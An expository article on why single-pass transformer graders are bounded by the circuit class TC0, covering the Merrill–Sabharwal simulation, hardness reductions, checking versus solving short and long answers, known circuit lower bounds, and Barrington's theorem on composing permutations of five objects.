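# Checking tasks believed to lie beyond constant-depth threshold circuits

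## A single transformer pass as a constant-depth circuit

A checking task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a question is right. Suppose a ball starts under cup 1, a page lists instructions such as "swap cup 1 and cup 3", and the proposed answer is that the ball ends under cup 5. A person would check this by tracking the ball one line at a time, so a page twice as long would take twice as many steps.

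A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) of its input. It updates all the vectors together in a fixed number of rounds, called layers, rather than going line by line. A transformer that outputs its verdict straight after the last layer, without writing intermediate text, is a single-pass grader. It uses the same number of layers for ten swaps as for ten thousand. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) discusses two real cases: process reward models, which score the steps of another model's reasoning, and Jev, a model TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, which returns a probability for every possible answer in one pass.

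The question of which checks fit into a fixed number of rounds is very similar to one about Boolean circuits that complexity theorists had studied for decades before transformers appeared. Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources they need. The proofs about single-pass graders show that a shallow circuit can imitate the transformer, so the grader can't perform any check that shallow circuits can't.

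### Circuits and the classes they define

A circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Bits enter at the input wires, each gate computes one bit from the bits that reach it, and a designated gate holds the output. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through on its way from an input wire to the output. The depth is also the time the circuit needs if all gates at the same level work at once.

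The familiar gates are AND, OR and NOT. A threshold gate with m inputs outputs 1 when at least k of them are 1. It is an AND when k = m, an OR when k = 1, and a majority vote when k is just above m/2.

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so a problem with inputs of every length needs a circuit family, with one circuit for each length n. A family has polynomial size if its circuits have at most about nᶜ gates for some constant c, and constant depth if their depth stays the same however large n becomes. If the circuits for different lengths may be unrelated, a family can "solve" even undecidable problems, because its designer can wire the right answer for each length into the circuit. A uniform family rules this out by requiring one simple algorithm, such as one that uses only logarithmic memory, to output the circuit for any given n.

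Six classes of problems matter for what follows.

| Class | What defines it | A problem inside it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | polynomial size, constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs | adding two n-bit numbers |
| TC0 | the same, with threshold gates added | majority vote over n bits |
| NC1 | polynomial size, depth O(log n), at most two inputs per gate | finding the value of a Boolean formula |
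| L | O(log n) bits of working memory | deciding whether two points of an undirected graph are connected |
| NL | the same memory, with guessing | the same question for a graph of one-way links |
| P | polynomial time | finding the output of a given circuit |

For uniform families they nest:

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Most of these inclusions have short proofs. A tree of two-input gates can count the ones among m inputs in depth O(log m), so it can replace a threshold gate. Stacking a constant number of these trees keeps the depth logarithmic, so TC0 lies inside NC1. A machine can evaluate a logarithmic-depth circuit while storing only its current path through it, which takes a few bits per level, so NC1 lies inside L. L lies inside NL because a deterministic machine is a special case of a nondeterministic one. Finally, a machine with O(log n) bits of memory has only polynomially many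 states, and a polynomial-time search can explore all the states its guesses could reach, so NL lies inside P.

Only the first inclusion, of AC0 in TC0, is known to be strict, because Majority is in TC0 and provably outside AC0. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) notes that nobody has even ruled out TC0 being equal to P. The claim that TC0 differs from NC1 is therefore a conjecture, though it is widely held.

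### The simulation, step by step

The central theorem comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022). It concerns log-precision transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and use O(log n) bits for each internal value on an input of n tokens. Twenty bits are enough to number a million positions, so a token's vector can point to a few other places in the text but cannot store the text itself. On a long input, the work therefore has to happen at many positions in parallel.

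Real hardware uses a fixed number of bits, but the model lets precision grow with input length so that a transformer can attend evenly to inputs of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) explain in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that even attention over n tokens gives each a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero at fixed precision once n is large enough. At that length, a fixed-precision model loses an ability that practical transformers have, because common 16-bit formats don't reach this limit at realistic lengths. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that bfloat16 supports even attention over about 10⁴² tokens and float16 over about 10⁸. Constant precision would also lower the upper bound. Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs that constant-precision transformers recognize only problems in AC0, which does not include majority.

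Within a layer the main operation is attention. For the token at position i, an attention head compares the vector hᵢ with every vector hⱼ by means of a similarity function s, adds up the scores, and uses them as weights in an average:

Zᵢ = s(hᵢ, h₁) + … + s(hᵢ, hₙ)

aᵢ = (s(hᵢ, h₁)/Zᵢ)·h₁ + … + (s(hᵢ, hₙ)/Zᵢ)·hₙ

A function f then combines the results of all the heads with the old vector hᵢ to produce the new one. It includes the feedforward network, the normalization and everything else that happens at a single position.

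The first of the proof's two ingredients is a lookup table. The trained functions s and f may be very complicated, but they act on only O(log n) bits at a time. A function of c·log n bits has at most 2^(c·log n) = nᶜ different inputs, so a circuit can list them all. The circuit has a row of NOT gates, then one AND gate for each possible input pattern, then for each output bit an OR gate over the patterns that make this bit 1. Its depth is 3 and its size is polynomial. For a text of 1,000 tokens and c = 2, the function takes about 20 bits as input and the table has about a million rows. Whatever weights training produces, some table of this size reproduces the function.

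The table trick fails for the two sums because each takes n numbers as input, which is far more than O(log n) bits. Merrill and Sabharwal first turn each floating-point number into an integer by shifting it according to its exponent. An exponent of O(log n) bits is at most polynomially large, so the shifted number has polynomially many digits. Adding n such integers is a classical TC0 problem. Threshold gates count the ones in each binary column, and a constant number of further levels combines these counts with their carries. The circuit then rounds the exact total to the allowed precision. The depth of this addition circuit is a constant, denoted d⊕.

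Now the depth of one layer can be counted:

1. A table computes the scores s(hᵢ, hⱼ), for all pairs of positions at once: depth 3.
2. An addition circuit computes the totals Zᵢ: depth d⊕.
3. A table computes each weighted vector from a score, a total and hⱼ: depth 3.
4. An addition circuit sums the weighted vectors: depth d⊕.
5. A table computes f at every position: depth 3.

That makes 9 + 2d⊕ per layer. Looking up the initial vector of each token, from its identity and its position, costs another 3 at the start. A transformer with d layers therefore has a threshold circuit of depth

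3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d

and n does not appear in it. A longer text makes the circuit wider, since there are more pairs to compare, and leaves its depth as it was. Other ways of dividing up the work change only the constants. The proof in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), for instance, treats the exponentials and the division inside attention as separate steps, and again arrives at a fixed depth for every layer.

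The circuits also form a uniform family, because an algorithm can print them by looping over layers and positions with counters that fit in logarithmic memory. So a log-precision transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in uniform TC0. This limit probably comes from the parallelism that makes transformers fast to train, and Merrill and Sabharwal conjecture that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit.

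With 96 layers and d⊕ = 10, a value chosen only for illustration, the formula gives a depth of 2,787. A page of forty swaps needs forty steps in sequence, so the theorem doesn't rule out a large transformer checking that page correctly. It doesn't show that the model can do so either, because the circuit's depth counts the wiring inside tables and sums, most of which is of no use for following a ball. The theorem does rule out a single fixed transformer that gets a problem outside TC0 right at every length. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise caution that their result holds for large enough n and concerns exact solutions.

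### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, O(log n) bits for each value, and a single pass. If the model can write tokens and read them back, as in a chain of thought, the circuit for one pass does not describe the whole computation, so the proof does not apply.

The result makes few other assumptions, so it is hard to avoid by redesigning the model. It holds for any weights and any training method, and for models in which a token can attend only to earlier tokens. According to the survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), transformers that use rotary position encodings, a common way to represent each token's position, also stay within the uniform TC0 bound.

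*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention stays in TC0 even if its values have polynomially many bits, such as n or n³, instead of log n. This removes most of the doubt about the precision condition, which had looked like the weakest of the three. Theorists often define transformers with exact real numbers, and early proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can relied on infinite precision, so the limit might have come only from rounding.

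Lookup tables are too large at that precision, since a table for n bits would need 2ⁿ rows. Chiang instead builds circuits for the arithmetic, using a 2002 theorem by Hesse, Allender and Barrington that TC0 circuits can multiply n long numbers together. A circuit that can compute products and powers can also compute the exponential function and the square root from the first terms of their Taylor series. The sums in attention need another method, because an exponent with polynomially many bits can represent a shift of exponential length, and the shifted digits would not fit into the circuit. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks with nearby exponents and adds each block exactly. The largest block sum then determines the result, except that the sign of the next largest may affect which way to round.

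Chiang has two further results. The first needs no approximation and covers transformers that have rational weights and no layer normalization, and that divide attention equally among the best-scoring positions. The second covers softmax transformers that compute with exact real numbers. If such a model's output always stays at least 2^(−nᶜ) from the boundary between yes and no, for some constant c, then the problem it solves is in TC0. A model could escape this result only if its output sometimes came closer to the boundary than that, and no physical machine could read differences so small. Chiang says these precisions go far beyond anything practical, but the results show that rounding was not the source of the limit.

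### Checks that TC0 can do

TC0 is a small class in theory, but it contains many of the checks that people want from a grader. The simplest is matching an answer against a reference answer, character by character. A circuit compares the two texts at every position in parallel and combines the results with one AND gate, so this check needs no threshold gates.

Threshold gates add the ability to count. Exactly k inputs are 1 if the test for at least k passes and the test for at least k + 1 fails. This is enough to check a word limit, tally votes or decide whether a number of items is even. Transformers can also count naturally. A head that attends equally to all n tokens, reading a 1 at the tokens of interest and a 0 at the others, returns the fraction of tokens that are of interest. The next step can compare that fraction with one half or any other threshold.

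Sorting reduces to counting. An item's place in the sorted list is the number of items smaller than it, with ties broken by position, and all these counts can run in parallel. Matching brackets of a single type also reduces to counting. The brackets balance if no prefix of the text contains more closing than opening brackets and the totals are equal. Merrill and Sabharwal write this condition as a sentence in first-order logic with an added majority quantifier ("for at least half of the positions i …"), and prove that every log-precision transformer is equivalent to some sentence of this logic.

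Arithmetic on long integers is also in the class. The schoolbook product of two n-bit numbers is a sum of n shifted copies of one of them, which the addition circuit can compute. Division is much harder to do in constant depth, and Hesse and his co-authors found a uniform circuit for it only in the early 2000s. A grader can check a proposed quotient and remainder without dividing, by multiplying the quotient by the divisor and adding the remainder. Division also gives an upper bound on what a transformer can compute in one pass. By a corollary in Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on logic, the yes-or-no output of any log-precision transformer on any input equals one particular bit of a quotient a/b, where simple logical formulas define a, b and the position of the bit from the input.

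A given transformer may be unable to do a check even if the check is in TC0. The theorem is an upper bound, and Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* why it is probably loose. Attention compares about n² pairs of tokens in each layer, while a TC0 circuit may use n³ or n¹⁰ gates. Transformers match TC0 exactly if enough blank padding tokens are added to the input. Even if suitable weights exist, training may not find them.

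Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer with 2d layers and hand-set weights that evaluates any threshold circuit of depth d, provided that the prompt spells out the circuit along with its input. The transformer uses two layers for each level of the circuit. In one, each wire's token retrieves the value of the gate that the wire comes from. In the other, each gate's token attends evenly to the gate's input wires, obtains the fraction that carry a 1, and compares it with the gate's threshold. Such a transformer can therefore carry out any TC0 check described in its prompt in a single pass, if it has enough layers for the circuit's depth.

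How hard an answer is to check can depend on how many intermediate steps it includes. If the answer to the cup problem records the ball's position after every swap, each position follows from the previous one and a single instruction, so a circuit can test all the lines at once and combine the results with an AND. He et al. make this point about running products in general: one pass can check a chain of steps if each step follows by a shallow computation from the input and a bounded number of earlier steps. If the answer gives only the final claim, "the ball is under cup 5", there are no intermediate positions to test. A constant-depth circuit that could check this claim for any cup could also find the ball, because five copies could run in parallel, one for each cup, and the ball would be under the cup whose copy accepts. Checking the final claim alone is therefore as hard, up to a constant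 factor in size, as following the swaps, and nobody has found a constant-depth threshold circuit of polynomial size that does that for inputs of every length.

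## How a check is shown to be too hard for one pass

Nobody has proved that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot follow a page of swaps. What theorists can prove is that if such circuits could do it, they could also solve a whole class of other problems, many of which look too sequential for them. Nearly every claim that some check is too hard for a single-pass grader rests on an argument of this form:

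1. Whatever a single-pass grader with log precision computes is in TC0.
2. The check X is hard for a class C under AC0 reductions. That is, for every problem in C, AC0 circuits can translate its instances into instances of X with the same yes-or-no answer.
3. If a single-pass grader did X without error at every length, X would be in TC0, and so would every problem in C.
4. Some problem in C is not in TC0.
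5. So no single-pass grader does X without error at every length.

The first premise is the simulation theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal, and the second must be proved separately for each check. The third follows from joining the circuit for the translation to the circuit for X. The translation turns an instance of n bits into an instance of X with at most about nᵏ bits, for some constant k. A TC0 circuit for X on inputs of that length has constant depth and size polynomial in n, so the two joined circuits form one TC0 circuit. The fourth premise is a conjecture when C is NC1, L, NL or P.

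The argument works only if the translation is computationally weak. A polynomial-time translation could solve an NC1 problem itself and output a trivially true or trivially false instance of X, so we would learn nothing about how hard X is. An AC0 circuit can't compute majority, so the instance of X it produces must retain the original problem's difficulty. The translation must also go from the known hard problem to X, because translating X into that problem only shows that X is no harder.

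A recent paper, *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, applies the argument to a task about chains. The model reads the links of two separate one-way chains in shuffled order, followed by a starting point, and must name the end of the chain that contains this point. The proof begins with the word problem for S5, the group of all permutations of five objects. The problem is to find the product of a given sequence of these permutations. It is NC1-complete, and the cup problem is a version of it. The proof translates it into the question of whether one point of a directed graph can be reached from another, and then translates that question into the chain task. If a fixed-depth transformer could always name the right end in one pass, TC0 would therefore equal NC1.

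The conclusion rules out perfect graders. If a grader were wrong at only finitely many lengths, a lookup table for those lengths could fix it while keeping its depth constant, so a grader for a check outside TC0 must make mistakes at infinitely many lengths. It might still be wrong on just one input at each of these lengths. Any claim about typical inputs needs a separate argument about average-case hardness, which is possible for permutations.

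The conclusion is safer when the class C is larger, because TC0 could equal NC1 and still differ from P. Two of the problems that Merrill and Sabharwal list as beyond a single pass are P-complete. One is deciding whether a given context-free grammar generates a given string. The other is Horn satisfiability, which means deciding whether a set of if-then rules and prohibitions is consistent. A perfect single-pass solver for either problem would show that all of P is in TC0, whereas one for the cup problem would show this only for NC1.

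### Short answers are as hard to check as to find

Most of this theory is about computing an answer, whereas a grader is given one to check. Checking can be much easier. Nobody knows a fast way to recover two primes from their product, but it is easy to check a proposed pair by multiplying them. If a question has only a few possible answers, though, checking can't be much easier than computing.

Let f(x) be the right answer to a question x of n bits, and suppose there are at most nᶜ possible answers, for some constant c. Suppose also that a TC0 circuit V outputs 1 on the pair (x, y) exactly when y = f(x). A new circuit can compute f by running one copy of V for each possible answer in parallel, with x as input and the bits of that answer fixed as constants. Only the copy with the right answer outputs 1, so bit j of f(x) is the OR of the outputs of the copies whose fixed answer has a 1 in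 position j. The new circuit has about nᶜ times as many gates as V and one more level, so f is in TC0.

If a question can have several right answers, a few more gates select the first accepted one in some fixed order. Conversely, a circuit that finds f(x) can check a proposed y by comparing the two.

The five copies used earlier for the cup problem are a small case of this proof. The proof covers yes-or-no verdicts, multiple-choice answers, input line numbers, and any integer of O(log n) bits. With 1,000 input tokens and a 20-bit answer, it needs about a million copies. These copies are part of a circuit, and the proof doesn't turn a transformer that checks answers into one of similar size that finds them. The proof relies on the fact, which Chiang also uses, that TC0 circuits can run side by side or one after another and the combined circuit is still in TC0.

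For short answers, a proof that a problem is hard to solve also shows that its answers are hard to check. Giving a grader only the final number does almost nothing to bring the task within TC0.

### Long answers can carry their own evidence

The proof fails when answers are long. An answer of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and a circuit with a copy for each would have exponential size. The conclusion can also be false in such cases, as it is for systems of linear equations.

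Merrill and Sabharwal include "linear equalities", the problem of finding x such that Ax = b, among the P-complete problems that a transformer can't solve in one pass unless TC0 = P. They cite a list of P-complete problems by Greenlaw and co-authors. The P-completeness result presumably concerns the version that also requires every entry of x to be at least 0. This condition lets equations express inequalities, since a·x ≤ b can be written as a·x + s = b with a new unknown s ≥ 0. The problem is then linear programming feasibility, which is P-complete. Without the condition, s could be negative and the equation would not restrict x.

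Plain linear systems over the rational numbers are easier. Known parallel algorithms solve them with polynomial-size circuits of depth O(log² n). If solving them were P-complete, every problem in P would have polynomial-size circuits that shallow, which few theorists expect.

Plain systems are still hard enough to serve as an example, because they can encode the cup problem. Take a page of n swaps. For each line t from 0 to n and each cup c, introduce an unknown x(t, c), meant to be 1 if a ball under cup c after t swaps will end under cup 5, and 0 otherwise. The equations are:

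- x(n, 5) = 1, and x(n, c) = 0 for the other four cups;
- x(t, c) = x(t + 1, c′), where swap number t + 1 moves whatever is under cup c to cup c′.

The system has exactly one solution, in which x(0, 1) is 1 if a ball that starts under cup 1 ends under cup 5. Suppose the page has two lines, "swap 1 and 3" and "swap 3 and 5". Then x(2, 5) = 1, so x(1, 3) = 1, so x(0, 1) = 1. Each equation depends on at most one instruction, so an AC0 circuit can produce the whole system. If a TC0 circuit could solve every rational system, TC0 circuits could also track the ball through the swaps, and TC0 would equal NC1.

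Checking a proposed solution x is in TC0, even though finding one is probably not. A circuit multiplies every entry of A by the matching entry of x, adds up the products in each row, compares each total with the matching entry of b, and combines the comparisons with an AND. All the rows run in parallel. The entries can be fractions, since Chiang shows that TC0 circuits can add n fractions by first multiplying all the denominators together to get a common one.

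Forty swaps give 205 unknowns. Even if each could only be 0 or 1, the parallel-copies proof would need 2²⁰⁵ copies, about 5 × 10⁶¹. The check is easy because the intermediate values serve as a witness, as they do in an answer that records the ball's position after every swap. Formulas have similar witnesses.

Satisfiability, another problem on Merrill and Sabharwal's list, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The difficulty of checking an answer depends on what the grader receives. If the answer is an assignment and the formula is a list of clauses, a circuit can test all the clauses at once, without threshold gates. If the answer is just "no assignment works", checking it is as hard as deciding satisfiability. In Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams says that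 a satisfying assignment is a short proof that a formula is satisfiable, but that theorists generally doubt that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable.

However, a longer answer is not necessarily easier to check. Suppose a question contains n separate pages of swaps and the answer lists only the n final cups. There are 5ⁿ possible answers, so the parallel-copies proof doesn't apply directly. The check is still as hard as for one page, because the other n − 1 pages might be blank and their entries trivially right.

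### How much evidence there is for the assumption

A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 seems far away. Someone would have to show that some problem in NC1, such as the cup problem, can't be solved by a family of threshold circuits of any constant depth and any polynomial size.

Separating constant-depth threshold circuits from NC1 requires a lower bound larger than every polynomial, and the known bounds are far smaller. They usually count wires, the total number of inputs to all the gates. According to *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024), the best known bounds show that certain problems need about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires at depth d, for a constant c greater than 1. This gets closer to n as the depth grows. If c were 2, it would be n^1.125 at depth 3 and about n^1.001 at depth 10.

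There is some hope of closing the gap, because for some problems a small lower bound on circuit size implies a large one. Eric Allender and Michal Koucký proved this in a result published in 2010, and the cup problem shows how it works. Suppose a TC0 circuit could compute the combined effect of n swaps with n³ wires. The list of swaps can be split into n^0.95 blocks of n^0.05 swaps each, and a small copy of the circuit can replace each block with the single rearrangement of the cups it produces. Each copy has n^0.15 wires, so together they have n^1.1. This shortens the list by a factor of n^0.05. After 20 such rounds one rearrangement remains, and the depth has grown 20-fold, which is still a constant.

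The same method works for any polynomial in place of n³ and any exponent above 1 in place of 1.1. If the cup problem has TC0 circuits, it therefore has TC0 circuits with almost linearly many wires. So to prove TC0 ≠ NC1, it would be enough to show that for one fixed ε > 0, no constant-depth threshold circuits with n^(1+ε) wires solve the problem, however large the constant depth. Allender and Koucký also point out that the "natural proofs" barrier, a theorem by Razborov and Rudich that rules out many methods for proving large lower bounds, doesn't rule out a bound of this size.

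An even smaller bound may be enough. After one round the page is shorter, so the next round can use longer blocks with the same number of wires, and the blocks can keep growing. Far fewer rounds are then needed, and the excess over linear size shrinks exponentially with the depth. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that a bound of the form n^(1 + c^(−d)) would suffice, which is the same form as the known bounds but with c closer to 1. This may mean that a proof is near, or that improving the constant is as hard as the original question. Chen, Peng and Wu call better bounds a major open question.

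Theorists do have one unconditional result for a much harder problem, computing the permanent of a matrix. Each way of picking n entries from an n × n matrix, one in each row and one in each column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. If the matrix uses ones and zeros to record which worker can do which job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job they can do. According to a footnote by Merrill and Sabharwal, Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is not in TC0 if the circuits are uniform in a strict sense, meaning that an algorithm can answer questions about their wiring in logarithmic time.

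The circuits in Merrill and Sabharwal's own simulation meet a looser uniformity condition, so they list the permanent as hard only under an assumption. But Chiang notes that later work put log-precision transformers in the strictly uniform class. Together, these results imply that no single-pass log-precision transformer can correctly answer every question of the form "is bit i of the permanent of this matrix 1?" If one could, polynomially many copies of its circuit would compute the permanent. The argument doesn't extend to checking a complete proposed value, because there are exponentially many candidates. It also doesn't help with swaps, formulas or graphs, which are far easier than the permanent.

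Williams gave even odds that TC0 and NC1 are different in *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity*, according to *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), a post on Richard Lipton's blog. Chiang cites Williams's paper for the remark that people often assume the separation. The estimate deserves some weight because Williams has done much of the modern work on circuit lower bounds, but it is one person's judgment, and he is more sceptical than most of his colleagues, having given P ≠ NP only an 80 percent chance.

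His reason, he tells Peterman, is that when someone proves a lower bound, it is typically one that everybody expected, while people keep finding algorithms that nobody expected. Failure to find a shallow circuit for the cup problem is then weak evidence that none exists. Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, rejects this reasoning for P and NP, where he thinks the probability of equality is close to zero, not 20 percent. He objects that it picks out a few surprises and ignores the many theorems that went as expected. Yet he names TC0 = NC1 as one of two collapses he could imagine, because constant-depth neural networks have turned out to be so powerful.

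Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to test such conjectures. If a transformer trained on a problem believed to lie outside TC0 perfectly solved instances harder than those in its training data, that would suggest the problem is in TC0 after all. The evidence would be modest, since any experiment tests inputs only up to some finite length. A failure would be even weaker evidence that the problem lies outside TC0, because training may miss a solution that exists.

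If TC0 equaled NC1, a constant-depth threshold circuit could solve the cup problem, but its depth might be enormous and its size a polynomial such as n¹⁰⁰. It would still be unknown whether a transformer of realistic size could solve the problem in one pass. The argument that P-complete checks are too hard for one pass would still hold unless TC0 also equaled P.

### A lower bound that needs no assumption

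Chen, Peng and Wu prove a limit for transformers directly, without relying on the conjecture. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the kind behind current chatbots, in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. It holds for any fixed number of layers, whereas earlier such unconditional results covered only one layer.

The task is to apply L functions in sequence. The prompt gives each function as a table, with one token per entry, and ends with a short query w. The computation starts from a given value i₀, and the first table turns it into i₁. Each later table takes the previous value together with a part of the query and returns the next value:

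i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂), …

The answer is the last value, i_L. The prompt lists the tables in the reverse of the order the computation uses them, so the table for the last step comes first. The tables also differ greatly in length, and the first one in the prompt is by far the longest.

This arrangement relies on the one-way flow of information in a decoder. The tokens of the longest table can't attend to anything after them, so their computation can't depend on which entries will matter. Later tokens can attend to the table, but each attention head returns only a weighted average. With H heads, d numbers per head and p bits per number, a token receives roughly H·d·p bits per layer. A short stretch of text can therefore receive only a little of what the long table contains.

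The proof turns this into an induction over the layers. After each layer, it keeps a large set of possible contents for the longer tables, all of which send the same information to the later part of the prompt, and it ensures that many intermediate values are still possible. The later tokens' queries in the next layer are therefore the same for all of these contents, so the proof can choose a smaller but still large set on which the next layer's information is also the same. After L layers, two versions of the longest table remain that give the final token identical information but require different answers, so the model must get one of them wrong.

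The result is that an L-layer decoder fails at this task on prompts of n tokens whenever

H·d·p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

The theorem holds even if L grows slowly with n, up to roughly log log n. A decoder with L + 1 layers can do the task with only one head per layer and vectors whose size is a power of log n, because the last token can look up one value in each layer.

The bound rules nothing out at practical sizes. With two layers, the exponent is 2⁻⁸, or 1/256. A model whose vectors hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each has H·d·p = 65,536, so the theorem doesn't apply to it until the prompt reaches 65,536²⁵⁶ tokens, a number with more than 1,200 digits. The theorem is valuable because it shows that unconditional proofs are possible for several layers, and that a fixed-size decoder with too few layers fails once the prompt is long enough.

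The theorem concerns computing the final value, but it also applies to some yes-or-no checks. A value in the task has O(log n) bits. If small L-layer decoders could decide, for every position j, whether bit j of the answer is 1, then O(log n) of them in parallel would produce the whole value with the same number of layers. At least one of these one-bit checks must therefore be hard, with a limit on H·d·p smaller than the theorem's by only a factor of about log n.

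The theorem separates decoders with L layers from decoders with L + 1 layers, and log-precision versions of both lie inside TC0. For each fixed L, applying L tables takes L lookups, which a constant-depth circuit can do. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1.

The proof also depends on tokens being unable to look ahead. In an encoder, where every token can attend to every other, about log L layers are enough for the same task. One layer spreads the query to all positions, and each later layer doubles the number of table lookups each position has combined. The known wire bounds can't be used to prove a limit for encoders either, because simulating one attention layer takes at least about n² wires, and those bounds rule out only circuits with far fewer.

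Chen and colleagues also show why a similar theorem for encoders would be hard to prove. They consider circuits of symmetric gates, such as threshold gates, whose output depends only on how many inputs are 1. An encoder with 6L layers can imitate any such circuit of depth L with s wires if H·d·p is about (s/n)² and the encoder's weights may differ between positions. A proof that some problem needs H·d·p of at least n^ε in encoders with 18 layers would therefore show that the problem needs at least about n^(1+ε/2) wires in symmetric circuits of depth 3. Nobody has a non-trivial lower bound for those circuits, even when the number of wires is linear in n.

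## Composing permutations

The word problem for S5 asks for the product of a list of permutations, that is, the one permutation out of 120 that has the same effect as carrying out the whole list in turn. Algebraists call such a list a word. The checking task supplies a proposed answer h as well and asks whether

g₁·g₂·…·gₙ = h

where g₁ acts first. Adding h⁻¹, the permutation that undoes h, to the end of the word turns this into the question whether the longer word has the product e, the permutation that leaves everything in place. A grader that can recognize e can therefore check any proposed answer.

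The cup problem allows only swaps and follows only one ball. Allowing only swaps makes little difference, because any permutation of five objects can be made with at most four swaps. Following one ball is still as hard as recognizing e, and the hardness proof shows why.

It is easy to show that the word problem is in NC1, which is half of the claim that it is NC1-complete. A circuit can multiply neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, until one permutation remains. Each multiplication is a lookup in a small fixed table, and each round halves the number of permutations, so the depth is O(log n). A word of 1,000 permutations takes ten rounds. The other half of the claim, that every problem in NC1 reduces to the word problem, contradicted a published conjecture.

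### Barrington's theorem

Barrington (1986), in *Bounded Width Branching Programs*, studied programs that read one input bit at a time and store only one of a few values between steps. Five values amount to less than three bits of memory, too little to count the ones in a long input. Barrington proved that five values are still enough to compute everything in NC1, including a majority vote, if the program may read bits repeatedly and run for polynomially many steps. This refuted a conjecture by Borodin and co-authors.

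In the proof, a program is a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and outputs one of two fixed permutations of five objects, depending on the bit, so the program turns an input x into a word of permutations. Let f be a yes-or-no function and let c be a 5-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects around one loop. For example, (1 2 3 4 5) moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. A c-program for f is a program whose word has product c when f(x) = 1 and the identity e when f(x) = 0. The proof builds such programs gate by gate.

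- **Input bit.** One instruction is enough: output c if the bit is 1 and e if it is 0.
- **Change of cycle.** For any two 5-cycles c and c′, some permutation t satisfies t⁻¹·c·t = c′. Multiplying the outputs of the first instruction by t⁻¹ on the left, and those of the last by t on the right, turns a c-program into a c′-program, because t⁻¹·e·t = e. The length stays the same.
- **NOT gate.** Take a c⁻¹-program for f and multiply both outputs of its last instruction by c on the right. The product becomes c⁻¹·c = e when f(x) = 1 and c when f(x) = 0. The length again stays the same.
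- **AND gate.** Let a = (1 2 3 4 5) and b = (1 3 5 4 2). Join four programs end to end: an a-program for f, a b-program for g, an a⁻¹-program for f and a b⁻¹-program for g.

The joined program has one of four products:

| f(x) | g(x) | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | e·e·e·e = e |
| 1 | 0 | a·e·a⁻¹·e = e |
| 0 | 1 | e·b·e·b⁻¹ = e |
| 1 | 1 | a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹ = (1 3 2 5 4) |

In the bottom row, object 1 goes to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3, and the other four can be traced in the same way. The result is again a 5-cycle, so the joined program is a (1 3 2 5 4)-program for "f and g". To make it ready for the next gate, a change of cycle uses the permutation t, which swaps 2 with 3 and 4 with 5, to turn (1 3 2 5 4) back into a. An OR gate is an AND gate with NOT gates on its inputs and its output.

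Only AND and OR gates lengthen the program, each by a factor of at most four, so a circuit of depth d gives a word of at most 4^d permutations. An NC1 circuit has depth at most k·log₂ n for some constant k, so its word has at most 4^(k·log₂ n) = n^(2k) permutations, which is polynomial in n. The program depends on the circuit and not on x, so a circuit that translates an input only has to use a single bit at each place in the word to choose between two fixed permutations, which AC0 circuits can do. Barrington (1989) shows in *Bounded-width polynomial-size branching programs recognize exactly those languages in NC1* that the correspondence also holds between uniform circuits and uniform programs.

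The final product is e or c, so a grader that can check the claim "the product is e" can compute f. Checking where one ball ends is also NC1-hard. The 5-cycle c moves every object, so a ball that starts under cup 1 ends there exactly when f(x) = 0.

The words grow quickly with circuit depth. A circuit of depth 3 may need 64 permutations, and one of depth 10 about a million. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, shortened the construction for balanced formulas of size s from about s² permutations to about s^1.81, or from a million to roughly 280,000 for s = 1,024. But with Barrington's construction, a page of forty permutations can encode arbitrary circuits only up to depth 2, so we learn little from the theorem about how hard such a page is.

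### Why it takes five objects

The AND gate depends on the expression a·b·a⁻¹·b⁻¹, called the commutator of a and b. If a·b = b·a, the commutator is e, so all four rows of the table give e and the gate cannot compute AND. This always happens in a commutative group, such as the integers from 0 to 59 under addition modulo 60.

In S3, the group of permutations of three objects, some commutators differ from e, so one AND gate works. But every commutator in S3 is a rotation, which moves the three objects around a loop or leaves them in place, and these rotations commute with each other. A second AND gate that takes the results of the first as inputs therefore always gives e.

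A group is solvable if repeating this step, keeping only commutators and their products each time, eventually leaves only e. S4 is solvable because it shrinks from 24 elements to 12, then to 4, then to 1. S5 is not, because it shrinks from 120 elements to 60 and then stays at A5, the group of even permutations. Barrington's construction can nest only a fixed number of AND gates in a solvable group, but any number in S5.

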